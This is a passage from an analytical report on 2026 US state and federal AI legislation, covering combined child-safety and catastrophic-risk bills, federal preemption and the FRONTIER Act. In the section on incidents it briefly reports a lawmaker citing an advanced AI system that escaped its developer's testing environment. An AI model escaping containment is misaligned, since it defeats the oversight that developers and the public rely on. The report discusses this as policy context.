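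On April 15, senators sent SB 2171 back to the Commerce and Labor Committee. The next day, the House passed HB 1898 by 94 to 0. LegiScan's last entry, for April 20, shows that the Senate received the House bill and "passed" it on first consideration, a formality for every bill in Tennessee. Kerry Roberts' *April 24, 2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a state senator's newsletter, reports that the General Assembly adjourned for good on April 23. BillTrack50 lists SB 2171 as dead on April 24. A newly elected legislature meets in 2027, so a sponsor would have to introduce a new bill.

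The Tennessee House's unanimous vote is weak evidence of support. Members already knew that the Senate had sent its version back to committee with about a week left, and they risk little by voting for a child-safety bill that is unlikely to become law. The House had probably just deleted the catastrophic-risk rules, but the bill's title still included "public safety", so anyone who judged by the title and the vote would conclude that the House had unanimously backed those rules.

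The narrowed bill is the closest of these cases to an experiment, because legislators appear to have removed the catastrophic-risk provisions and kept nearly everything else. The bill still failed, so those provisions can't have been its only problem.

The catastrophic-risk provisions may have done lasting damage to the bill even though they were removed. By the time Yeager presented the amendment, the trade groups had organized against the bill and most of the session had passed. CCIA's letter attacking the catastrophic-risk language is dated April 10, several days after the Senate committee had apparently removed it. The Council for Citizens Against Government Waste was still objecting to published risk thresholds in a letter dated April 13 (CCAGW, 2026). These objections were still relevant because the House had not yet adopted its own amendment, but they show how long the provisions kept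 attracting opposition. The bill might have met less resistance, or at least had more time to overcome it, if it had covered only children from January.

### Connecticut's third attempt

Connecticut's SB 2, a broad bill on high-risk AI systems, shared much of its design with Colorado's 2024 law. The Connecticut Senate passed versions of the bill in 2024 and 2025, but each died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* attributes the 2025 threat to his concern that the bill could hamper innovation.

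In 2026 Senator James Maroney, who had led the work on SB 2, tried again with SB 5, "An Act Concerning Online Safety". Its 39 sections cover subjects including AI companions, social media, automated hiring decisions, labels for AI-generated content and layoffs related to AI. The bill also contains measures that businesses might like, such as planning for a program in which companies could test AI products under lighter rules. The governor's office gave the bill "qualified support", according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 21 2026* (2026), and the Senate passed it 32 to 4.

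SB 5 covers more harms than SB 2 did, but its duties are much lighter. Employers have to tell applicants and staff when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, but they don't have to audit the software for bias or assess its risks. Chatbot companies have to adopt protocols for users at risk of suicide and stop their products from encouraging violence or disordered eating in minors. Only the attorney general can enforce the chatbot and hiring rules.

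The frontier section requires even less. It borrows California's terms, including "catastrophic risk" and "large frontier developer", but requires no safety framework, transparency report or incident report. Like SB 53, it bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees who have reasonable cause to warn of a catastrophic risk. By January 2027, large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for these warnings, keep the employee informed and show the warnings to the company's directors every quarter.

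Suppose an employee discovers that a developer has skipped a test it promised to run. In California, that may violate SB 53, which requires the company to follow its own published framework, and a covered employee can report the violation. Connecticut's law doesn't require a framework, so the employee would have to connect the skipped test to a substantial danger of catastrophe. Few people who work on frontier models are likely to be in Connecticut, so the section will probably have little effect unless other states copy it.

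The frontier section was in Connecticut's bill early, as part of a package, rather than being added later to a bill that was already popular. The General Assembly's history lists a proposed bill, which in Connecticut is usually a brief outline, and then a full committee bill drafted on February 25. The bill's long statement of purpose already refers to "internal processes concerning frontier models" and reads like a description of that full draft. If it is, the section was there before the public hearing on March 4 and survived a committee substitute and a Senate amendment.

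It is less clear whether the section was ever stronger. "Internal processes" fairly describes the reporting channel in the final law, but it could also describe a safety framework. The first full draft may have had only the whistleblower rules, in which case Connecticut's sponsor asked for little and got it, or it may have had more and legislators weakened it. The statement's wording fits the first explanation a little better, since it doesn't mention publishing plans or reporting incidents to the state.

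### Bills that covered only chatbots

Utah's HB 438, also by Fiefia, was about companion chatbots and had no frontier provisions. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) is the version he introduced. The version late in the session would have barred chatbots from encouraging self-harm or violence and required a referral to crisis services for suicidal users and consent before a company used a minor's data. Legislative leaders supported the bill, and the House passed it 68 to 1. It fell three votes short in the Senate in the last days of the session, according to KSL.

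HB 438, which had no catastrophic-risk provisions, got much further than HB 286, with a nearly unanimous House vote and a vote on the Senate floor, but it also failed to become law. This suggests that those provisions may not have been the only obstacle to HB 286. The comparison is limited, however, because the two bills asked for different things. HB 438 regulated what a chatbot could say, which may worry a legislator more than a duty to publish a plan. HB 286 without its public safety plan would have been a closer comparison, but nobody voted on that version.

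Tennessee's SB 1700, the *Curbing Harmful AI Technology (CHAT) Act*, by Senator Raumesh Akbari and Representative Harold Love, both Democrats, did worse. As introduced, it would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot "capable of" any of seven kinds of behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. It would also have required a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot wasn't human, and let families sue for punitive damages.

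An amendment by Senator Paul Bailey, who chaired the Commerce and Labor Committee, replaced the bill's entire text with a study by a state commission, due by the end of January 2027. A second amendment removed the deadline. The study appears to be going ahead, since TACIR (2026), the commission's research plan on AI and child safety, includes interviews with states that have adopted measures like those in the original bill.

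SB 1700 had no catastrophic-risk provision to attract opposition, but it still lost every duty it would have placed on companies. This could be because its capability standard resembled the one in California's AB 1064, or because its sponsors belonged to the minority party. HB 1898, which had 15 Republican sponsors and one Democrat, kept its child-safety duties to the end.

A related Tennessee bill, HB 1951, did pass. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, would have made it a crime to deploy an AI system that encourages suicide. Roberts' newsletter describes the enacted version only as a felony of "coercive suicide", without mentioning AI. Tennessee's legislators were willing to respond to suicides with a new law that year, but may have found a criminal offense easier to accept than rules for technology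 companies.

### Comparing the explanations

| Bill | What it combined | Opposition | Main change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Plans for catastrophic risk and child safety; whistleblower rules | White House; legislative leaders after its letter | No concessions sought by the White House | No final House vote |
| Tennessee HB 1898 and SB 2171 | Plans for catastrophic risk and child safety | Trade groups; White House suggested narrowing | Catastrophic-risk half probably removed | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
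| Connecticut SB 5 | Chatbots, social media, hiring, frontier whistleblowers and more | Governor had opposed SB 2 | Much lighter duties than SB 2 | Law |
| Utah HB 438 | Companion chatbots only | Not clear | Not clear | Passed the House, failed in the Senate |
| Tennessee SB 1700 | Chatbots only | Committee chair proposed a replacement | Became a study | No duties on companies |

The best evidence that combining child safety with catastrophic risk hurt the bills is what opponents said. Schultz contrasted protecting children with the rest of HB 286, NetChoice used the frontier provisions to argue that SB 2171 fell outside the executive order's exception, and the White House reportedly asked Tennessee to narrow its bill. In both states the frontier provisions drew an opponent with great influence over Republican legislators. There is no similar evidence that the child-safety provisions protected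 the frontier ones. Parents' support did not revive HB 286, and when Tennessee's sponsors had to give something up, they apparently dropped the frontier provisions and kept the child-safety ones.

Connecticut passed a bill that combined child safety and catastrophic risk, but the bill's frontier section requires so little that it is weak evidence for combining them. Companies that fought a public safety plan in Tennessee had much less reason to fight the internal reporting channel in Connecticut's bill.

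Lighter duties can't be the whole explanation, because the Illinois General Assembly approved heavier ones. SB 315, a frontier transparency bill, would require yearly outside audits, which California had dropped from SB 53 the year before. The bill was awaiting enactment when *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) suggested that it might be the strictest such law in any state. Illinois, like Connecticut, has a Democratic legislature and governor, who have less reason than Republicans to worry about displeasing a Republican White House.

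The effects of party control and White House attention are very hard to separate in these states. The administration is known to have intervened over HB 286 and HB 1898, both from Republican states, and there are no reports of a similar letter to Connecticut. Republican control alone did not prevent regulation of chatbots, since most of the chatbot laws in Brennen's count came from Republican-controlled states. Legislators there could regulate chatbots to protect children without a public fight with a president of their own party. Such a fight was harder to avoid with a bill that had catastrophic-risk provisions.

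Timing made the opposition more effective, because opponents did not have to vote the bills down. Utah leaders postponed HB 286 about three weeks before the session ended, and Tennessee senators returned SB 2171 to committee with eight days left. No roll call therefore shows how many members objected, or whether they objected to the child-safety or the catastrophic-risk provisions. Connecticut's House passed SB 5 only five days before its deadline, so a late dispute could have stopped that bill too.

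### How much two failures can show

Most bills fail, so the failure of two package bills is not very surprising. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted more than 60 bills centrally about chatbots early in the 2026 sessions, and by midyear states had enacted 14 chatbot laws. The counts don't cover exactly the same bills, but they suggest that a chatbot bill had at best about a 23 percent chance of passing by then. If adding catastrophic-risk provisions made no difference at all, the chance that two independent bills would both fail would be

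$$(1 - 0.23)^2 \approx 0.59.$$

So Utah's and Tennessee's bills would both have failed in about three cases out of five even if the frontier provisions had done them no harm. The two bills also shared a text and faced the same White House two months apart, so together they provide less information than two unrelated bills would. The statements from Schultz, the White House and the trade groups are therefore better evidence than the outcomes.

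A comparison with chatbot bills can help show whether catastrophic-risk provisions hurt a child-safety bill, but not whether child-safety provisions help catastrophic-risk ones. Testing the second effect requires a comparison with frontier bills without child-safety provisions, preferably in the same state. Neither Utah nor Tennessee is known to have considered such a bill in 2026.

Illinois comes closest to testing whether frontier rules need a child protection plan to pass. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan list its SB 3261, along with Nebraska's LB 1083, as following the same model as Utah's and Tennessee's bills, which combines child protection plans with frontier rules. SB 3261 also required an outside auditor. Illinois legislators also had SB 315, a separate frontier bill with audits, and they sent that one to the governor. This suggests the frontier rules did not need a child protection plan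 to pass in Illinois, but it doesn't show that they would have passed without one in Utah.

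## Congress: child safety bills, frontier AI bills and the preemption of state law

Congress can override the state laws on frontier AI. Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times since 2025 to preempt state AI laws, and child safety has affected nearly every attempt. Supporters promised to spare state child-safety laws, and later offered to pass federal child-safety bills in exchange for preemption. Child-safety bills also competed with frontier AI bills for time in the same committees.

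### The moratorium and its exceptions

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their main budget bill. States could have kept enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud, but not most laws written specifically for AI. The House text had no exception for child safety, so California could not have enforced a law like SB 243, then still a bill.

The budget bill was an attractive place to put a ban on state AI regulation because Republicans badly wanted the bill and the Senate could pass it with a simple majority. But Senate rules require each provision of such a bill to have a real effect on federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state regulation has little effect on either. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition on federal broadband money.

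In late June Cruz agreed on a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act. The moratorium would last five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Exempt laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

That condition could have undone much of the exception. A law that makes chatbot companies check users' ages or pay for audits intentionally burdens them, and courts would have had to decide how much of a burden was too much. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later, saying it could let technology companies keep exploiting children. She argued that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed federal ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her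 amendment deleting the moratorium.

The vote is good evidence that the moratorium could not pass in that form, but opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete the moratorium because the compromise had already collapsed and he had nothing left to gain by defending it. Child safety was also only one of the objections. Many governors and state attorneys general, including Republicans, did not want to lose their power over AI generally.

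### What the executive order exempted

Republican leaders tried again later in 2025 to block state AI laws through the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. They gave up in early December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, credited its removal to a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, unions and others.

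On December 11 President Trump signed the executive order that later came up in the Utah and Tennessee debates. In Section 8, he told two of his advisers to draft a federal law preempting state AI laws. The draft had to exempt lawful state laws on child safety and on a state government's own use of AI, as well as most state rules on data centers.

This exception limits only what the advisers could recommend to Congress. Other sections, which contain no such exception, direct the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. So when NetChoice and the Secure AI Project disagreed about whether Tennessee's combined bill fell within the exception, the dispute was about what federal legislation the advisers could recommend. The exception did not protect even a bill purely about children from a federal lawsuit.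 However, the administration had little to gain from suing over such a bill, and the exception was a fair guide to what it would tolerate.

The White House published its National AI Policy Framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to give parents more control, to require AI services to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and to stop states from regulating AI development. It proposed no duties for developers to manage catastrophic risk.

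The framework's child-safety exception was narrower than the order's. States would keep their generally applicable laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. Such bans apply to everyone, while SB 243 applies only to companies offering companion chatbots. Read literally, the framework did not promise to spare chatbot laws, although they make up most of the new state laws protecting children from AI.

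### Preemption in exchange for child safety

In March 2026, Blackburn published a discussion draft that reflected the conditions she had set in 2025 for accepting preemption. It combined the Kids Online Safety Act with new duties for chatbot companies and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. It would also require large frontier developers to adopt protocols for catastrophic risk and report on them to the Department of Homeland Security, and it would preempt state laws on catastrophic risk. Of the federal proposals, it was the closest to the combined bills in Utah and Tennessee.

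In June, Axios reported that the White House was negotiating with key senators over a smaller trade. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that would have blocked state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and a federal age-verification requirement. Blackburn was leading the drafting.

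The reported list has no catastrophic-risk provision. The negotiators may have dropped the one in Blackburn's draft, or reporters may have described only the better-known parts. The omission is weak evidence that the provision was removed, because the terms come from a news report, not a published bill.

Supporters of child safety had reasons to accept a three-year block on state laws in exchange for the Kids Online Safety Act. Sponsors had been trying to pass the bill since 2022, and it would outlast the block. But states were passing chatbot laws quickly, and the bill was written mainly for social media, games and messaging. Like Britain's Online Safety Act, it doesn't clearly cover stand-alone chatbots. Depending on the wording of the preemption, children could have ended up with more protection from social media but less from chatbots.

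The package also drew opposition from free speech groups, many of which had fought age checks and the Kids Online Safety Act long before anyone attached preemption. The June offer evidently did not settle the matter, because by September senators were negotiating over preemption in a different bill.

The trade posed a less obvious problem for catastrophic-risk provisions. Members who want preemption have to offer something in return, and they could offer rules for frontier developers. If they can offer child-safety bills instead, which are more popular, they have less reason to accept frontier rules. The two kinds of legislation would then compete, even though hardly anyone opposes one because they support the other. This is an inference from the terms on offer, and no negotiator is on record as having reasoned this way.

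### The Kids Online Safety Act's duty of care

The Kids Online Safety Act has changed a great deal while keeping the same title. Blackburn and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in February 2022. That version would have required platforms to act in minors' best interests and prevent harms including the promotion of self-harm, eating disorders and "other matters" that threatened their health. State attorneys general could have enforced this duty, and LGBTQ groups feared that some would use the open-ended list against websites about gender and sexuality.

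In early 2024 the sponsors narrowed the duty to the design of a platform's features, such as autoplay and notifications, and left its enforcement to the FTC. Several of those groups dropped their opposition, and the Senate passed the bill that July. A House committee then cut anxiety, depression and eating disorders from the listed harms and limited the duty to the largest companies, but the full House never voted on the bill.

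The Senate sponsors reintroduced their bill with a duty of care in May 2025. The version House Republicans released that December had no duty of care and instead required "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against four kinds of harm: serious threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale or use of drugs and similar products, and financial harm from deception.

| Dimension | Senate bill, May 2025 | House bill, December 2025 |
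|---|---|---|
| Harms | Includes suicidal behavior, eating disorders, some depression and anxiety, and compulsive use | Violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, deceptive practices |
| Duties | Reasonable care in designing features; safeguards and parental tools | Reasonable policies and procedures; safeguards and parental tools |
| State laws | States may protect minors more strongly | Preempts state laws that relate to the bill's provisions |

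If a platform's recommendations sent a depressed teenager many videos about suicide, as happened to Molly Russell and to Jennie DeSerio's son, Mason Edens, the Senate bill would let the FTC ask whether the company had taken reasonable care in designing its recommendations. The House bill does not list suicide among its harms, and it would also have stopped states from filling the gap with a law on the same subject.

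House Republicans argued that a duty of care would invite lawsuits over lawful speech and that a narrower bill was more likely to survive in court. The argument has some merit, since judges have blocked several state laws on children's use of social media. But the families who campaigned for the bill were mostly concerned about the harms that the House removed from it.

On June 29, 2026, the House passed a package of child-safety legislation. Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*, calls the package bipartisan and says the debate "isn't about child safety alone". The vote did not settle the duty of care or preemption between the two chambers. Senators had their own bills, including the Kids Off Social Media Act, which the Commerce Committee had approved in 2025. That bill would keep children under 13 off social media and bar platforms from using personal data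 to recommend content to anyone under 17, so it doesn't rely on a standard of reasonable care.

The DEFIANCE Act had a simpler text and still stalled. It complements the Take It Down Act by letting victims sue the people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026 (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026). The House had not taken it up by November 17, when Paris Hilton and other advocates held a press conference to demand a vote (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026). The bill contains no catastrophic-risk provision and no general preemption of state AI laws, so neither can explain the delay.

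### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their own proposal on preemption, the 269-page draft Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) groups its contents into four pillars: frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research. The draft is a package that includes the text of several existing bipartisan bills, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains, but it has no section on children.

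The catastrophic-risk provisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) were stricter than those of the state laws it would have replaced. The draft used California's thresholds for casualties and damage, but it would also have required large developers to get outside audits twice a year from government-licensed organizations. A developer that skipped an audit could have owed up to $1 million a day. California requires no audits, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

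In exchange, states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Both the ban and the audit requirement would have expired after three years. States would have kept their general laws and their rules for AI that companies had already deployed.

Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the bill does not distinguish this from preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would also have preempted some of California's rules on disclosing training data and marking AI-generated content.

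Critics also raised child safety, though the draft was not about it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but objected that states had already done "far more for Americans on issues like child safety". Most of those state laws regulate deployed chatbots, so the draft would have left them in force. His comparison is therefore better evidence of Congress's failure to act on child safety than of what states would lose under the draft.

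The draft, however, defined development to include evaluating a model before deployment to decide whether it was safe enough. A state law might require a company to assess the dangers to children before releasing a chatbot, as California's SB 1119 now does. A developer that released a new model and a chatbot together could have argued that this assessment was part of development, and so beyond the state's power to regulate. The preemption section lacked an explicit exception for laws protecting minors, which would have prevented that argument.

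ARI's president, Brad Carson, complained that the bill turned the states' floor into a "federal ceiling", and the group ran advertisements in Massachusetts against preemption. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

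### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the same six sponsors, from both parties, introduced the frontier part by itself as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as having developed out of the broader framework. The sponsors kept the catastrophic-risk rules and dropped the sections on jobs, education, fraud and research. Tennessee legislators apparently did the opposite, removing the catastrophic-risk rules from their bill and keeping the rest.

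The table compares the June draft with the July bill, using the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Dimension | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same figures, but from a single incident; adds help with cyber weapons |
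| AI systems | Models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Same |
| Regulated parties | Developers with yearly revenue above $50 million; strictest duties above $500 million | All frontier developers; more duties for those that spend at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and most for those that spend $10 billion |
| Duties | Published framework, incident reports, audits twice a year, whistleblower protection | Published framework, incident reports, yearly audits; continuing outside assessment of the largest developers |
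| Enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Same, plus emergency orders with penalties of up to $10 million per day |
| State laws | Preempts laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Preempts frontier rules on transparency, audits and incident reports; keeps laws protecting minors |

The bill shrank in some places and grew in others. It requires a single incident and excludes publicly available information, two changes that CalChamber's coalition had won in California. But developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, a duty that California and New York had cut. The summary lists no whistleblower section. It also doesn't list whistleblowers among the subjects of state law that the bill preempts, so California's rules on them would probably survive.

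The FRONTIER Act's new test for size changes which companies have the heavier duties. A start-up that earned $150 million over three years and spent $3 billion on AI would have avoided the strictest duties under the June draft because its revenue was too low, but the Act treats it as a large developer. A retailer with $2 billion in yearly revenue that spent $300 million training one frontier model would have been a large developer under the draft but is not one under the Act. Spending on AI is a better guide than revenue to how capable a company's models are likely to be.

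The text would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better training methods let a company build a dangerous model with less computation, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction.

The standard for assessing the largest developers is weaker than it first appears. Their safeguards have to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be

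$$0.01 \times \$5\ \text{trillion} = \$50\ \text{billion}.$$

Under this reading, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would meet the standard, though most people would want much better odds. Regulators could interpret the standard more strictly, since the text contains no rule for weighing a benefit against a death.

The largest addition let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could last 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days, renewable, on a full finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, so the bill would probably replace that improvised use of export controls with a limited power.

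The sponsors had also narrowed preemption, as LawAI recommended, although the summary mentions no expiry date. The summary's wording is a little confusing because it describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" on developers, but the laws it lists as targets are the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and SB 53, which was not new.

For sponsors of combined state bills, the exception for minors matters most. If Tennessee had enacted the March version of HB 1898, the FRONTIER Act would have overridden most of the public safety plan and left the child safety plan in place. Congress would in effect have split the bill where the Tennessee Senate's committee apparently did. Putting a frontier rule in the same bill as a child safety rule does not protect it if federal law preempts each provision separately.

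### Incidents and the call for stronger rules

Frontier AI bills had lacked the kind of concrete event that helps child-safety bills advance, but one had occurred by July 2026. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported the FRONTIER Act by citing an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. In August her fellow sponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a September markup and new language on containing models. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, connects this push to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

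The bill moved more slowly than British ministers had after the Grok scandal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action after its referral on July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. The article's subheading mentions a measure with audits and incident reports, which sounds like the FRONTIER Act, but LegiScan's record does not show that the act was among the 11.

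In November, three other House members proposed rules for frontier AI that would not preempt state law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announces the SAFE AI Act, which includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The White House had opposed Utah's frontier bill nine months earlier.

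The sponsors released only an outline of the bill and said they were still taking advice on the text. Leaving state laws in place addresses the objection that safety groups raised most often to Obernolte and Trahan's proposal. It also gives the companies and Republicans who want preemption much less reason to support the bill.

### Competition for the Senate committee's time

The Senate's main bill had no public text by mid-September. Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating it, and Reuters learned its terms from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a summary of the Reuters report, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release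 of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

Those terms go further than SB 53 and would revive something like the release ban that Newsom vetoed in SB 1047. But the negotiators could drop them before anyone sees a draft. They were still discussing how much power the government should have, and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Their public statements were more cautious. Cruz wrote that he was working with the other two on biological and nuclear threats, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

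Cruz said in September that his committee might hold a markup. He had cancelled one planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation.

This is the most direct evidence that child-safety bills can delay frontier ones. Both kinds of bill go mostly to the Commerce Committee in the Senate and to Energy and Commerce in the House, and a committee can hold only a limited number of markups before a recess. Schattschneider's idea that conflicts displace each other fits, although here the children's bills displaced the debate about catastrophe. Still, child safety is an easy reason for a chairman to give, and the committee may have had little to consider at the markup Cruz cancelled, because the negotiators had not agreed on a frontier text.

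If one bill had covered both subjects, the committee would not have had to choose, but a dispute over either subject could have delayed both.

### The 2027 defense bill

In the autumn of 2026, the annual defense bill was the best remaining vehicle for AI provisions. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for 2027. The senators in charge of the bill had also prepared a manager's amendment, a set of changes that they propose together.

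Mollenkamp reports that the bundle included a child-safety bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. It would also penalize certain platforms for failing to report child sexual abuse material. Durbin, who retires in January, urged Congress to finish the defense bill before the session ended. A separate bill, which the two senators introduced on November 16, would stop companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration.

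A year earlier, Republican leaders had dropped AI preemption from the defense bill because it was too divisive. The Hawley–Durbin provision had a better chance of becoming law because it had sponsors from both parties and a far narrower purpose. But the Senate still had to adopt the manager's amendment that contained it, and the provision then had to stay in the bill through negotiations with the House.

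### Where the bills stood at the end of 2026

The table gives each proposal's latest documented step before December 5, 2026.

| Proposal | Main subject | Public text | Latest documented step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act, Senate version | Children and platforms | Bill | Reintroduced in May 2025 |
| House child-safety package | Children online | Bill | Passed the House on June 29 |
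| DEFIANCE Act | Sexual deepfakes | Bill | Passed the Senate on January 13; no House action by November 17 |
| NO FAKES Act | Voice and likeness | Bill | Introduced; no further progress by August |
| Hawley–Durbin liability bill | Child sexual exploitation | Bill | In the Senate defense bill's manager's amendment on November 17 |
| Blackburn's framework | Children, likeness, frontier AI and more | Discussion draft | Published in March; reported talks on a smaller package in June |
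| Great American AI Act | Frontier AI, workforce and more | Discussion draft | Frontier part became the FRONTIER Act in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier AI | Bill | Referred to House committees on July 23 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Frontier AI | None | Reported terms in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier AI | Outline | Released on November 19 |

Child-safety and deepfake bills had got further than frontier bills. Each chamber had passed at least one child-safety or deepfake bill, while no frontier bill had reached a floor vote. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Kids Online Safety Act had a four-year head start on the FRONTIER Act. Attaching frontier rules to a popular children's bill may not help them pass, since the children's bills had not got through both chambers despite their popularity.

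Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by Democrats. Cruz will no longer chair his committee or decide which bills it considers. Democratic chairs may prefer the SAFE AI Act's approach of leaving states free to do more. But Trump can veto a bill, and the White House has been asking for preemption for more than a year, so members who want federal frontier rules will probably still have to bargain over state laws.

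## Experiments and surveys on how AI harms are framed

When legislators change how they frame the harm a bill addresses, they often change its duties too, so you can't tell from the bill's history which change won the votes. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes an example from Idaho. HB 118 of 2019 covered software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first warned that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required evidence that it wasn't. When that argument met resistance in committee, supporters argued for transparency instead and dropped the requirement, and the bill passed unanimously. Opponents may have preferred the new argument, or just a bill that did little more than open records to the public.

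Experiments can separate these explanations by giving randomly chosen groups different wording and keeping everything else the same.

### What gets a legislator's attention

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, ran an experiment on all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. As they explain in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), they sent each legislator one of six emails, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet. Both kinds emphasized either economic and geopolitical issues or social and ethical ones. A control group received only basic information about the think tank helping to run the study.

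The researchers counted a legislator as engaged for clicking on the story or fact sheet, clicking to register for the webinar, or attending it. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with the control email, and facts did about as well. Social and ethical issues interested legislators as much as economic ones did, regardless of party.

The 30 percent is a relative increase, and the researchers' summary gives neither the underlying rates nor a margin of error. Suppose that 10 percent of the control group engaged and 13 percent of those who got a story did, with 1,200 legislators in each group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would be

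$$0.03 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{1200} + \frac{0.13 \times 0.87}{1200}} \approx 0.03 \pm 0.026.$$

With these made-up rates, the true increase could be anywhere from about 5 to 55 percent. Pooling several story emails would narrow the range, but the exact figure of 30 percent is not very reliable.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because it took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when many legislators had never seen an AI bill. The summary also mentions no email about catastrophic risk.

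Jacobson and the Schiffs published their study in 2026, but they surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They got 129 responses, a rate of about 2 percent. Ninety-six percent of respondents favored careful management of AI, but support fell to 45 percent for a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans chose formal government regulation.

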